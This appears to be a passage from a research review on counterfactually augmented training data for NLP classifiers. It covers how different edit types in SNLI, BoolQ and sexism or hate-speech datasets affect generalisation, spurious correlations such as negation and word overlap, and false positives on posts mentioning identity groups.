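Training on lexical edits or insertions improved accuracy on the same type of edit by more than four points. But the models scored below the baseline in 11 of 15 comparisons on types absent from their training data. Training on insertions caused the largest drop, from 69.3% to 55.0% on negation. It also lowered accuracy by eight points on quantifier edits, such as changing "two children" to "three children".

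Resemantic edits are the main exception. Models trained on them beat the baseline on lexical edits, insertions and deletions. Joshi and He attribute this to the breadth of the category. Oddly, these models scored slightly below the baseline on resemantic edits. Models trained on insertions also did well on deletions, probably because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Both kinds of pair contain a shorter sentence and a longer one, and the classifier has no information about which is the original.

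The baseline's 1,400 separate examples contain more variety than 700 examples and a near copy of each, so some of the shortfall could come from having fewer distinct sentences. Comparing models trained on lexical edits with models trained on insertions avoids this problem, because both groups had the same number of seeds and edits. On lexical tests, the lexical models scored 79.7% and the insertion models scored 67.8%. On insertion tests, the lexical models scored 68.6% and the insertion models scored 79.3%. Each group did better on the kind of edit it was trained on, so the kind of edit does seem to matter.

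Whether classifiers do badly on other edits because they neglect unedited features is less clear. Adding "tall" to a hypothesis about a man usually turns an entailment into a neutral pair, because nothing in the premise implies that he is tall. If most insertions work this way, a classifier could learn to associate long hypotheses with "neutral". It would then do badly on other edits because it relied on length, a by-product of the editing, even if it still recognised the robust features. The accuracies alone can't distinguish these explanations.

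### The same experiment on BoolQ

The results for BoolQ were much better. Training only on counterfactual data gave accuracy no better than guessing, so Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 original training questions with counterfactual data of one type and compared the result with training on all the originals.

Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on a different type in 10 of 12 comparisons. Lexical and resemantic edits each improved accuracy on every type tested. Training on lexical edits raised accuracy from 57.1% to 66.8% on insertions and from 69.0% to 80.8% on resemantic edits, which is more than the 75.6% from training on resemantic edits directly. Only the models trained on negation fell below the baseline on any type. They scored 63.2% on lexical edits, compared with a baseline of 65.8%, and 66.7% on resemantic edits, compared with 69.0%. Both differences are about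 as large as the variation between runs, so they are only weak evidence of harm.

This difference between the tasks may come mostly from the share of counterfactual data in the training set, rather than from the difference between questions and hypotheses. In the BoolQ experiment, that share was only 7%, so RoBERTa could still learn about the unedited features from thousands of ordinary questions.

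### How much of the harm survives a repeat

Joshi and He report two more versions of the SNLI experiment in an appendix. In one, they drew five different samples of training data instead of one. In the other, they used 7,000 training examples, of which 700 were counterfactuals and the rest were ordinary SNLI examples, including the seeds. The next table gives each model's difference from the matching baseline in percentage points, based on the average of its published accuracies on the five edit types it had not trained on.

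| Edits used for training | Original experiment | Five samples | 7,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | −4.7 | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Insertion | −6.4 | −2.2 | +0.5 |
| Resemantic | +0.5 | +3.3 | +0.7 |

With five samples, lexical edits help instead of hurting, because the models trained on them did better than before and the baseline did worse. Joshi and He had fewer than 800 lexical pairs to choose from, so any two samples of 700 must be nearly the same. Most of the lexical models' improvement is therefore probably due to chance differences between training runs. Those differences were large in the original experiment, where the lexical models' accuracy on insertions had a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

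Only the models trained on insertions still fell below the baseline, which they did on four of the five other types. Their accuracy on negation was 57.8%, against 66.8% for the baseline. This is the most persistent sign of harm in the experiments, but the negation test has only 80 examples, half of them unedited seeds. The original gap of 14 points amounts to about 11 examples. Retraining the model doesn't reduce the uncertainty from such a small test, because every run is tested on the same 80 examples. Joshi and He also chose the best version of each model using held-out edits of the type it had trained on, which may have favoured specialised models.

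With 7,000 examples, the insertion models matched the baseline on negation, at 77.3%. No model fell more than 1.5 points below the baseline on any edit type. With all edit types pooled, each of the three models beat the baseline by 1.5 to 2.0 points. The linear model predicts much of this recovery. With three labels, an unedited feature keeps 25% of its correlation with the label when half of the training examples are counterfactual, and 85% when 10% are. The experiment increased the amount of ordinary data and reduced the share of counterfactuals at the same time, so it does not show which change mattered more.

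### More types, more data and a stronger model

Real counterfactual datasets mix many types of edit, and going by the linear model, variety should help. To test this, Joshi and He started with insertions and added one type at a time, with 700 seeds and 700 edits each time. They measured accuracy on MNLI, an NLI dataset with premises from ten sources, including government documents, whereas SNLI's premises are short descriptions of scenes. Accuracy rose as they added types, and with all types included it exceeded the accuracy from training on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples.

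This result is encouraging, but insertions had generalised worst in the earlier tests, so replacing them with almost any other type of edit might have helped, whether or not it added variety. Starting with resemantic edits would have been a harder test, because a mixture would then have had to beat the type that generalised best.

Collecting more edits eventually stopped helping. Up to about 2,000 examples, counterfactual data gave better MNLI accuracy than the same amount of ordinary SNLI data, but beyond that, the ordinary data did better. For BoolQ, Joshi and He tested on yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset. The two kinds of data did about equally well at around 1,000 examples, and adding more counterfactual data made the results worse. They suspect that new edits mostly repeat the old types, while each ordinary example has some chance of containing a robust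 feature the classifier has not yet seen.

The benefit also depended on the model. These are the average MNLI accuracies over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 59.7 ± 0.3 | 73.8 ± 1.2 |
| Counterfactual data | 60.2 ± 1.0 | 70.0 ± 1.1 |

BERT's gain of half a point is too small to mean much, but RoBERTa's loss of almost four points is well outside the variation between runs. Joshi and He attribute the difference to RoBERTa's training on more text before fine-tuning, which they say lets it learn from rare but informative examples in ordinary data, so it has less to learn from the edits. That is plausible, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and extending the result to much larger models would be risky.

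### Comparison with the same amount of ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman had already examined dataset size in 2020. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three training sets: 1,700 SNLI seeds, the same seeds with their counterfactuals (8,300 examples in total), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They drew five samples of the ordinary examples. In each round of training, they made 20 runs with randomly chosen learning rates, batch sizes and starting points, and compared the median accuracies.

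Huang and colleagues tested on about 20,000 MNLI examples and found that counterfactuals helped no more than ordinary examples. Joshi and He found a worse result for RoBERTa, where counterfactuals caused a loss, but neither study found an advantage at full size. Huang and colleagues also tested on ten categories of challenge examples, covering areas such as numerical reasoning, antonyms, spelling errors and logic. Most showed the same pattern as MNLI. The clearest exception was negation, where training on the augmented set gave worse results than even training on the 1,700 seeds alone.

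They suggest a simpler reason for the missing advantage, which is that minimal edits add little new language. They counted the distinct sequences of words in each training set:

| Training set | Distinct words | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 seeds | 3,500 | 21,500 |
| Seeds and counterfactuals (8,300) | 4,800 | 42,500 |
| Ordinary SNLI (8,300) | 6,200 | 60,200 |

Adding the counterfactuals multiplied the number of examples by five but only doubled the number of distinct four-word sequences. The ordinary set of the same size had about 40% more distinct sequences. On this account, a classifier can perform worse because it was trained on fewer distinct phrases, without having unlearned anything.

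Both accounts predict that the benefit of editing will level off as a dataset grows, so Joshi and He's learning curves can't distinguish between them. A shortage of phrases does not easily explain why training on insertions or lexical edits helped with the same type of edit and hurt with the other, since the training sets had the same number of examples and seeds. These experiments are therefore better evidence for a problem specific to edit types, although they are smaller and noisier.

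### When cheap edits are worth buying

Even if a counterfactual is no more useful for training than an ordinary example, editing can be worthwhile when it costs less. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this trade-off in *More Bang for Your Buck*, using BoolQ. They asked workers to flip a question's answer by adding or removing up to four words. The workers had to keep writing versions of each question until one left a RoBERTa model with low confidence in the right answer. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers removed those without an agreed answer. This turned about 4,000 seed questions into 17,000, from which Joshi and He took their BoolQ edits. Some of the edits kept the original answer, so the set mixes counterfactuals with other small variations.

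Suppose that a new question costs 1 unit and an edited one costs *r* units. A cluster of *c* questions, with one seed and *c* − 1 edits, then costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, and a budget *b* buys

*C* = *b* / (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*)

clusters. Khashabi and colleagues paid about $0.20 for each edited question and estimated that a new one would cost $0.60, which makes *r* one third. A cluster of four then costs 2 units, so a budget of 1,500 buys 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions, instead of 1,500 unrelated ones.

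With this budget, buying edited data gave better results when *r* was 0.6 or lower. At a ratio of one third, the researchers estimated gains of about 10% on a set of edits written by experts and 5% on MultiRC. When edits cost as much as new questions, the results were similar. In a separate test with 3,700 questions in every training set, cluster size made no difference on two of the three test sets. But when the researchers fixed the number of seeds at 1,000 and treated edits as free, accuracy rose with every edit they added to a cluster. This supports editing when new examples are scarce, as they may be in a language with few texts.

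Khashabi and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the full datasets and reported these accuracies:

| Training data | BoolQ | Edited BoolQ | Expert edits | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BoolQ | 86.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| Edited set, with its seeds | 78.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| Both | 85.5 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 78.8 |

The first two training sets are almost the same size, with 9,427 and 9,727 questions. Training on the edited set gave much better results on edits by the same pool of workers but slightly worse results on edits by experts. This fits with a classifier learning the habits of particular editors, although the experts' set has only 339 questions. Training on both sets gave the best results on every test except BoolQ itself, but it also doubled the amount of training data.

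The MultiRC column is hard to reconcile with Joshi and He's finding that performance on MultiRC fell as they added edited questions. They measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall, because the test has many more answers of one kind than the other. Khashabi and colleagues measured accuracy on 260 questions, so their six-point gain is about 16 questions. Neither result establishes whether a large set of BoolQ edits helps on outside data.

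The case for saving money is also weaker for NLI. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020), Bowman and colleagues compared five ways of collecting NLI examples, including two in which writers edited existing text. Writers took three to four minutes per prompt under every method, although the researchers had expected the existing text to speed up the work. If that holds for counterfactual edits, *r* is close to 1 and editing saves almost nothing. Huang and colleagues cite this finding when they conclude that counterfactual editing has no obvious value for collecting training data under current methods. The $0.60 for a new BoolQ question was also an estimate, because Khashabi and colleagues did not know what the original questions had cost.

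### Tests on newer models

Searches found no repeat of the edit-type experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether a narrow set of edits would harm a current model. Larger models might be less affected because they have more prior knowledge, but none of the experiments above tests this.

The closest later test, *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023), also used RoBERTa. Researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 examples from one challenge set at a time and tested it on all of the sets. Training on changes to characters improved accuracy on the original test sets. Training on changes to numbers or locations lowered accuracy on both the original and the challenge sets. This is further evidence that the type of edit matters and that training on one type can lower accuracy on examples outside it.

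Researchers have since studied other questions. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, studied how to check whether counterfactuals written by language models really have a new label. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, used newer models to write counterfactuals in six languages, but they trained a multilingual BERT classifier on them and did not vary the type of edit.

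For programming tasks, *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) is closer to the original design. The researchers fine-tuned 14 versions of each of six code models, some on a single type of change and others on a mixture. However, the changes were noise that the models should ignore, so unlike counterfactuals, they do not flip the label. They also tested each single-type model only on unaltered inputs and on changes at the same level, so they did not test whether training on altered characters harms a model's handling of altered words or sentences.

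## How editing made negation and word overlap more predictive of the label

The SNLI edits left some robust features untouched, and they also strengthened two spurious correlations that researchers had already found in unedited NLI data. Hypotheses with a negation word are usually contradictions, and hypotheses made up of the premise's own words are usually entailments.

### Where the two correlations come from

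Both correlations begin with the way people write NLI examples. The workers who wrote SNLI saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate a contradiction. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the false hypothesis is that she is not taking money for any of them. Such words are individually rare, and none of the five most distinctive of SNLI contradictions appears in more than 3.2% of them.

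Negation, unlike film genre, affects the label. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives the example premise "I love dogs". "I don't love dogs" contradicts it, but "I don't love cats" is neutral. A classifier has to use the word "don't" to detect the contradiction, but it will mislabel the neutral sentence if it treats that word as sufficient evidence of a contradiction.

Word overlap can also predict the label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the example of "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" also contains every word of that hypothesis but does not entail it. Among MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, they counted 2,158 entailments and only 261 non-entailments. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the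 hypothesis, as when "I don't care" is the premise for "I care". A classifier could label these 133 correctly by learning a second shortcut based on negation while keeping the one based on overlap.

### Why a small edit tends to follow the same patterns

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked workers to make "a small number of changes" and to leave everything else alone. Inserting "not" is often the smallest change that makes a true sentence false. It keeps the sentence grammatical, and the worker doesn't have to think of an alternative to anything in the premise. It is less useful for making a neutral hypothesis, which needs a detail that the premise neither supports nor rules out.

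Workers following the same instructions leave most of the hypothesis unchanged, so a hypothesis that shared many words with its premise will still share most of them after editing. To make a hypothesis true, a worker can delete an unsupported detail, such as "while camping" from a sentence about a woman washing dishes, or copy a word from the premise, and both changes raise the overlap. To make it neutral or false, the worker usually has to add something that isn't in the premise, such as a soccer field for students who are in a lecture hall, and this lowers the overlap.

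The original SNLI writers probably did much the same thing. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and suggest that workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

Further results for the hypothesis-only classifier from the first section show that the editors reproduced many of SNLI's old patterns. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton also tested the version trained on the full SNLI data on edited pairs:

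| Test set | Accuracy of the hypothesis-only classifier |
|---|---|
| Original pairs | 69.0 |
| Pairs with a rewritten premise | 15.4 |
| Pairs with a rewritten hypothesis | 53.2 |
| Always choosing the most common label | about 34.6 |

The 15.4% follows from the design. Each original hypothesis appears with two rewritten premises, one for each of the other labels. If the classifier was right about the original, it is now wrong about both rewritten pairs. If it was wrong, it is now right about one of the two. Its expected accuracy is therefore (100 − 69)/2, or about 15.5%.

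The classifier did much better than chance on the rewritten hypotheses, so the editors' new words must often have been the kind that SNLI's writers had used for the same label. If the new words had carried no clue to the new label, the figure would have been about as low as the previous one, because the words the editors kept still point to the old label. The hypothesis was still less informative than before, so editing weakened these cues overall, but it made negation a stronger cue.

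### What Joshi and He counted

Joshi and He measured both correlations in the SNLI seeds and in the counterfactual data. For negation, they took every example whose hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "n't" and counted the labels. For overlap, they took every example in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. He's slides give the exact shares:

| Examples counted | Data | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
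|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Seeds | 19% | 29% | 52% |
| | Counterfactual data | 19% | 14% | 66% |
| Overlap above 90% | Seeds | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| | Counterfactual data | 77% | 13% | 10% |

The 66% in the second row means that two thirds of the hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions. The three labels are about equally common in both sets, so each share would be near 33% if there were no correlation. Guessing "contradiction" for every hypothesis with a negation word would be right 52% of the time among the seeds and 66% in the counterfactual data.

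Among negated hypotheses, the share of entailments did not change. The share of contradictions rose by as much as the share of neutral examples fell, perhaps because editors seldom used negation to make a hypothesis neutral. In the group with high overlap, contradictions fell the most. Sentence length may partly explain this. Most SNLI hypotheses have ten words or fewer, and a hypothesis that short exceeds 90% overlap only if all of its words are in the premise. When an editor contradicts such a hypothesis by adding "not", the pair usually drops out of the group.

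Joshi and He do not say whether the figures for counterfactual data cover only the edits or also their seeds. If the seeds are included, they lower the averages, and the correlations among the edits alone must be even stronger. In either case, the earlier rule for amplification implies that editing strengthened both correlations.

The increase must come from the rewritten hypotheses. Rewriting the premise leaves the hypothesis unchanged, including any "not", and produces one new pair for each of the other two labels. If 52% of the negated seeds are contradictions, only 24% of the pairs made from them by rewriting the premise will be. Together, the seeds and these new pairs are split equally among the three labels.

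Negation could become much more predictive even though Joshi and He classified only about 3% of the edits as negation edits. The shares describe only hypotheses with a negation word, and few seeds had one, so a small number of insertions could change the shares substantially. The shares alone don't show how much harm to expect, because a strong correlation that applies to few examples may have little effect on a classifier.

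### Whether classifiers relied more on negation

Joshi and He compared classifiers trained on counterfactual data with classifiers trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples. They tested both on two challenge sets in which relying on negation tends to give the wrong answer.

One was a stress test by Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, who added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. The added clause is true whatever the premise, so it leaves the correct label unchanged, but it puts a "not" in every hypothesis. The other set consisted of ordinary MNLI development examples whose hypotheses contain a negation word but are not contradictions. The accuracies below are averages with standard deviations:

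| Training data | Stress test | MNLI subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 57.5 ± 4.6 | 63.3 ± 3.8 |
| Counterfactual data | 49.6 ± 1.5 | 55.7 ± 4.2 |

Accuracy fell by about eight points on both. With five runs per figure, as in Joshi and He's other experiments, each gap is at least three times its standard error, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the drops.

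It is harder to show that negation caused the whole loss, because the stress test measures more than negation. Naik and colleagues also tested the ending "and true is true", which has no negation word. On average, the accuracy of their six models fell from 70.5% on unaltered examples to 53.3% with this ending and 47.2% with "and false is not true". The ending without negation thus caused a drop about three quarters as large as the one with it. A classifier that does badly on the stress test may therefore be bad at handling strange endings rather than negation.

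The MNLI subset avoids this problem because people wrote its hypotheses in the ordinary way. But RoBERTa also lost 3.8 points on MNLI as a whole after training on counterfactual data. If Joshi and He used the same kind of model here, about half of the 7.6-point loss on the subset could reflect that general decline. The rest is consistent with greater reliance on negation. Testing contradictions that contain a negation word would be a more direct check, because a classifier that relied more on negation should do better on them. Joshi and He don't report such a test.

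The earlier finding by Huang, Liu and Bowman adds some independent support, although both studies used the same SNLI edits. Negation was the clearest case in which training on their augmented data gave worse results than training on the seeds alone. Taken together, the results suggest that the edits probably made models rely more on negation, but how much more is uncertain.

### Why the overlap test was uninformative

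For word overlap, Joshi and He used HANS, a challenge set that McCoy and colleagues built from templates. It has 30,000 sentence pairs in which all of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. Half are labeled "entailment" and half "non-entailment", which combines "neutral" and "contradiction". A classifier that always predicts entailment gets only the entailed pairs right.

On the non-entailed half, the classifiers trained on ordinary SNLI and on counterfactual data both scored below 10%. Editing therefore didn't fix the problem, but the score with ordinary SNLI was already too low for the test to show whether editing made it worse.

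HANS may also exaggerate how much classifiers depend on overlap. He reports the accuracy of two MNLI-trained models on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, taken either from HANS or from MNLI itself:

| Model | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2 | 93.6 |

If BERT simply treated overlap as entailment, it would fail on both sets. It does much better on MNLI, which suggests that many of its failures on HANS come from unfamiliar sentence constructions, such as the premise "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" paired with the hypothesis "The doctor believed the lawyer". An MNLI subset like the one used for negation would have been a better test of the edits. Joshi and He showed that editing strengthened the correlation between overlap and the label in the data, but not that it changed what classifiers learned.

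### From stronger correlations to new ones

All these measurements come from edits to one dataset, SNLI, and concern correlations it already had. Joshi and He also argue that editing can introduce new correlations, but they support this with the extreme hypothetical case described earlier, in which editors reverse every entailment by inserting a negation.

He's slides illustrate the idea with two reviews, "The book is good" and "The movie is boring". An editor changes them to "The book is not good" and "The movie is fascinating". In a simple word-counting classifier, "not" had no weight before the edits but has a negative weight after them, while "good" loses its positive weight. This result follows from how the four-sentence example was built, so it shows that edits can create a new correlation, but not how often real editors create one.

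Editing can also create new correlations by leaving traces such as extra length or awkward phrasing. Whether these traces predict the label depends partly on the original labels of the examples that editors change, even if no individual edit is bad.

### Editing in one direction

The simplest way for an editing trace to become predictive is for all the edits to have the same new label. Sen and colleagues trained their sexism classifiers on data of this kind, because the only counterfactuals available were sexist posts that workers had edited to be non-sexist. The training set had this composition:

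| | Sexist | Not sexist |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 50% | 25% |
| Edited posts | 0% | 25% |

If every edited post carried a recognisable trace and no original did, every post with the trace would be non-sexist, and two thirds of the posts without it would be sexist. A classifier could then reach 75% accuracy on this training set by looking only for the trace, compared with 50% for guessing.

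Real traces are less reliable, but they can still help predict the label. If a trace appears in 40% of edited posts and 10% of originals (invented figures), it will appear in 25% of the non-sexist posts, half of which are edited, and in 10% of the sexist posts, none of which are edited. The 15-point gap between the labels is half the 30-point gap between edited and original posts, as it would be for any trace in a mixture with these proportions.

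The harm would appear after deployment, when the classifier sees only unedited posts. A classifier that relied entirely on the trace would flag all of them as sexist, and one that relied partly on it would flag too many. Sen and colleagues found more false positives after training on counterfactuals, but they attribute the increase to gender words. The calculation shows only that editing traces could have contributed.

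Language models can learn to use a superficial feature that predicts a label. In one experiment, researchers gave two versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a prompt of labelled film-review sentences in which a feature such as punctuation predicted the label perfectly. GPT-3 then did much better on new sentences that fit the pattern than on sentences that broke it. The gap was smaller when the labels were words such as "Positive" instead of digits, when the prompt contained 32 examples instead of 8, or when the correlation was weaker. The researchers inserted these features deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how noticeable the traces of ordinary editing are.

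### Editing in both directions

When equal numbers of edits go in each direction, a trace that is equally common in both does not predict the label on its own. But a classifier can still recover the old correlation by combining the trace with the topic.

In the romance example from the first section, 80% of the originals are positive and 80% of their edited versions are negative, so the genre doesn't predict the label overall. But a classifier that can recognise edits can predict "positive" for an original romance and "negative" for an edited one, and be right 80% of the time. Since a deployed classifier receives only unedited text, the genre would influence its predictions just as it did before anyone edited the data.

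The linear model doesn't capture this possibility. Suppose the genre *t* is +1 for romance and −1 for horror, and the origin *m* is +1 for an original and −1 for an edit. If 80% of the original horror reviews are negative, neither *t* nor *m* covaries with the label *y*, but the average of *ytm* is 0.6. A neural network can learn to use this combination, but a classifier that adds up separate evidence from *t* and *m* can't.

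The danger grows with the classifier's ability to recognise edits. If it correctly identifies a share *q* of both originals and edits, and its mistakes are unrelated to the genre and the label, the combined rule is right with probability

0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*.

BERT distinguished edited film reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. The rule would then be right 66.4% of the time, a figure that comes from calculation rather than an experiment. It shows how much information the genre could still provide, but a classifier might have little use for the genre when words such as "awful" predict the label better.

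Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's experiments on film reviews can't show whether this happened. Genre words lost their influence in the SVM, but that SVM was linear and could not have learned the combined rule. BERT could have learned it, but its gains on Yelp and Amazon reviews would not show whether it did, because reviews of restaurants and kitchen appliances rarely mention film genres. A suitable test would use unedited film reviews in which the genre points to the wrong label.

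The risk may be lower for the SNLI edits. Editing left clear traces in the long film reviews but much fainter ones in SNLI's short sentences. SNLI has two rewritten hypotheses for every original, so always answering "edited" is right 66.7% of the time. When classifying text as edited or original, BERT reached only 69.7% accuracy for hypotheses and 64.8% for premises.

### A test of the same problem with images

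Researchers have tested a similar problem with synthetic images. Suppose that most photographs of waterbirds in a training set show water and most photographs of landbirds show land. Synthetic pictures of the rarer combinations can be added until the background no longer predicts the type of bird. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) point out in *From Fake to Real* that a classifier can then learn that water means a waterbird in a real picture and a landbird in a synthetic one. This is like the combined rule from the film reviews, with the background replacing the genre and the picture's origin replacing the editing trace.

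They prove that no set of added synthetic images can remove every such correlation, because adding images does not change the real ones. Among the real images, the background still predicts the label as well as it did before. The same argument applies to counterfactual text whenever a classifier can tell the edits from the originals.

To measure the effect, Qraitem and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of dogs and birds in which at least 95% of each class had its usual background. They generated the synthetic images with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text descriptions. The next table gives accuracy on real images, both for the worst combination of animal and background and on average across combinations:

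| Training images | Worst combination | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6 | 68.1 |
| Synthetic only, balanced | 51.2 | 77.0 |
| Real, with synthetic images filling the gaps | 59.5 | 75.6 |
| Real, with a balanced synthetic set added | 48.9 | 76.8 |
| Real first, then synthetic | 59.6 | 82.8 |
| Synthetic first, then real | 72.6 | 83.4 |

Mixing in synthetic images was still much better than using real images alone, so if the classifier did learn to use whether an image was real or synthetic, this reduced the benefit of the added data but didn't cancel it. Training on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards gave the best results. Qraitem and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the classifier never trains on both kinds of image in the same stage, and so has less opportunity to learn the combined rule.

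The table only partly supports that explanation. Training on real images first also kept real and synthetic images apart, but for the worst combination it did no better than filling the gaps in a single mixed set, so the order of training evidently matters too. The synthetic test images provide more specific evidence. A classifier trained with synthetic images filling the gaps should have trouble with a synthetic waterbird on water, because it has learned to associate synthetic water with landbirds. Its accuracy on the worst combination of synthetic images was only 68.7%, compared with 89.2% for training on synthetic images first. The classifiers trained on mixed sets also represented real and synthetic images as separate clusters, which suggests they could distinguish the two.

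These results make the combined rule a realistic concern for edited text, but the effect may differ in size. The synthetic images were new pictures from a 2022 generator, whereas an edited review keeps most of its original words and may be harder to recognise as edited. Newer generators may also leave fainter traces, although *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) still describes a gap between natural images and those made with simulators that often takes extra training steps to bridge.

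## Why edits to gender and identity words raised false positives

Classifiers for sexism and hate speech need to use words such as "women" and "immigrants", because the label depends partly on whether a post is about a group of people. Training on counterfactual data made classifiers rely on these words more. Their accuracy on outside data improved, but they also flagged more harmless posts that mention such groups.

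### The favourable results

*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) compared classifiers trained only on original examples with classifiers trained on the same number of examples, some of them counterfactual. The sentiment data were film reviews that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected. The sexism data came from *Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020), for which crowdworkers edited tweets and statements from psychological questionnaires to remove the sexism. The hate speech data came from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), for which 20 trained annotators wrote posts, then edited hateful ones to make them non-hateful and vice versa.

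Counterfactuals made up half of the training data for sentiment and hate speech, and a quarter for sexism, where the edits ran in only one direction. The outside test data were social media posts that other researchers had collected. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

| Task | Test data | BERT, originals only | BERT, with counterfactuals | Logistic regression, originals only | Logistic regression, with counterfactuals |
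|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Home | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| | Outside | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Sexism | Home | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| | Outside | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech | Home | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| | Outside | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Every score fell on the home data and rose on the outside data, as one would expect if the classifiers had stopped using quirks of the home data.

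### Two kinds of edit

Sen and colleagues then asked which edits helped. They use "construct" to mean what a classifier is meant to measure, such as sexism. A construct-driven edit changes the words that indicate the construct, which they take to be gender words for sexism and identity words for hate speech. A construct-agnostic edit uses a device that would work for many constructs, such as negation or hedging.

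To sort the edits, they wrote a program that looked up the words each edit had added or removed in word lists. An edit to a sexist post counted as construct-driven if any of those words was on the gender list, and otherwise as construct-agnostic. The program was right about 89 of the 100 edits they checked by hand. The method is still rough, since an edit that adds "not" and removes "women" counts as construct-driven.

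By this measure, 79% of the sexism edits were construct-driven, compared with only 23% of the hate speech edits. The most common hate speech edits, at 55%, changed words expressing emotion or opinion, which count as construct-agnostic for that task. In a further experiment, counterfactuals of a single kind made up 10% to 20% of the training data. On outside data, construct-driven edits worked best for sexism, and an equal mixture of the two kinds worked best for hate speech.

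Logistic regression assigns one weight to each word, so its weights show what changed. These are some of the weights towards "sexist":

| Word | Originals only | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| women | 3.67 | 6.08 |
| woman | 2.39 | 4.31 |
| girl | 2.14 | 3.92 |
| man | 2.48 | 3.92 |
| football | 2.98 | 1.25 |

The shift from football to gender is clear, but small differences mean little because the two classifiers may have ignored different common words. For hate speech, the highest-weighted words changed from an odd mix that included "love", "rude" and "everyone" to slurs and names of groups. Sen and colleagues conclude that training on counterfactuals reduced reliance on spurious features and increased reliance on robust ones, which they call "core" features.

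That conclusion depends on which words count as core. They also tried a second list of words that were common in both the home and outside data and informative about the outside labels. On that list, the difference between the two sexism classifiers was much smaller. For hate speech, the classifier trained only on originals had more core words once the comparison went far enough down the ranking.

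The weights towards "not sexist" also suggest that the editing left a pattern in the data. After training on counterfactuals, "people", "person", "adults", "kids" and "grownups" were among the strongest signs that a post was harmless. Editors probably used these words to replace "women" and "men".

### How the word comes to stand for the attack

For example, one edited pair changes "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". The words "should not commentate on sport" appear once with each label, so only "females" and "AI" separate the two posts, and the classifier can learn to associate "females" with sexism.

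The original post is sexist because it is about women and says they should be kept out of a job. The edit changes only the first of these features, so it is incomplete in Joshi and He's sense. Changing the post to "Females should commentate on sport" would instead encourage a classifier to rely on the prohibition and ignore the word "females". A classifier trained on both edits would be more likely to require both features before flagging a post.

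Samory and colleagues suggest edits that keep the gender words, such as changing "women are usually not as smart as men" to say that women are usually just as smart, or that they are usually shorter. But most of their crowdworkers' edits changed a gender word, perhaps because replacing "women" with "people" takes less thought.

Gender words were already a strong cue before anyone edited the data. In the unedited home test data, they appear in 501 of the 534 sexist posts (94%) and 385 of the 690 others (56%), a gap of 38 percentage points. In the augmented training data, half of the non-sexist examples are edited. Assuming that the original training posts resemble the test posts, the effect of editing depends on how many edited posts still contain a gender word:

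| Edited posts with a gender word | All non-sexist posts with one | Gap from sexist posts |
|---|---|---|
| 94% (editors leave every gender word) | 75% | 19 points |
| 56% | 56% | 38 points |
| 15% (every edit to a gender word removes them all) | 35% | 59 points |

The last row is an extreme case, because some edits swap one gender word for another or leave a second one in place. The correlation grows whenever gender words are rarer in the edited posts than in the original harmless ones. The larger weights on gender words suggest this happened.

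A classifier that has learned this correlation will tend to flag harmless posts about women. It may also flag people who report abuse, because someone who writes "My boss told me that women can't do this job" uses the same words as the boss.

### Testing harmless posts that mention a group

Sen and colleagues (2022) tested for this problem using the same training mixtures and two sets of unedited posts. The first set, which they call the identity subgroup, contains the posts in the outside data that include a word from their lists. It has 1,178 sexist and 1,046 harmless posts for sexism, and 625 hateful and 865 harmless posts for hate speech.

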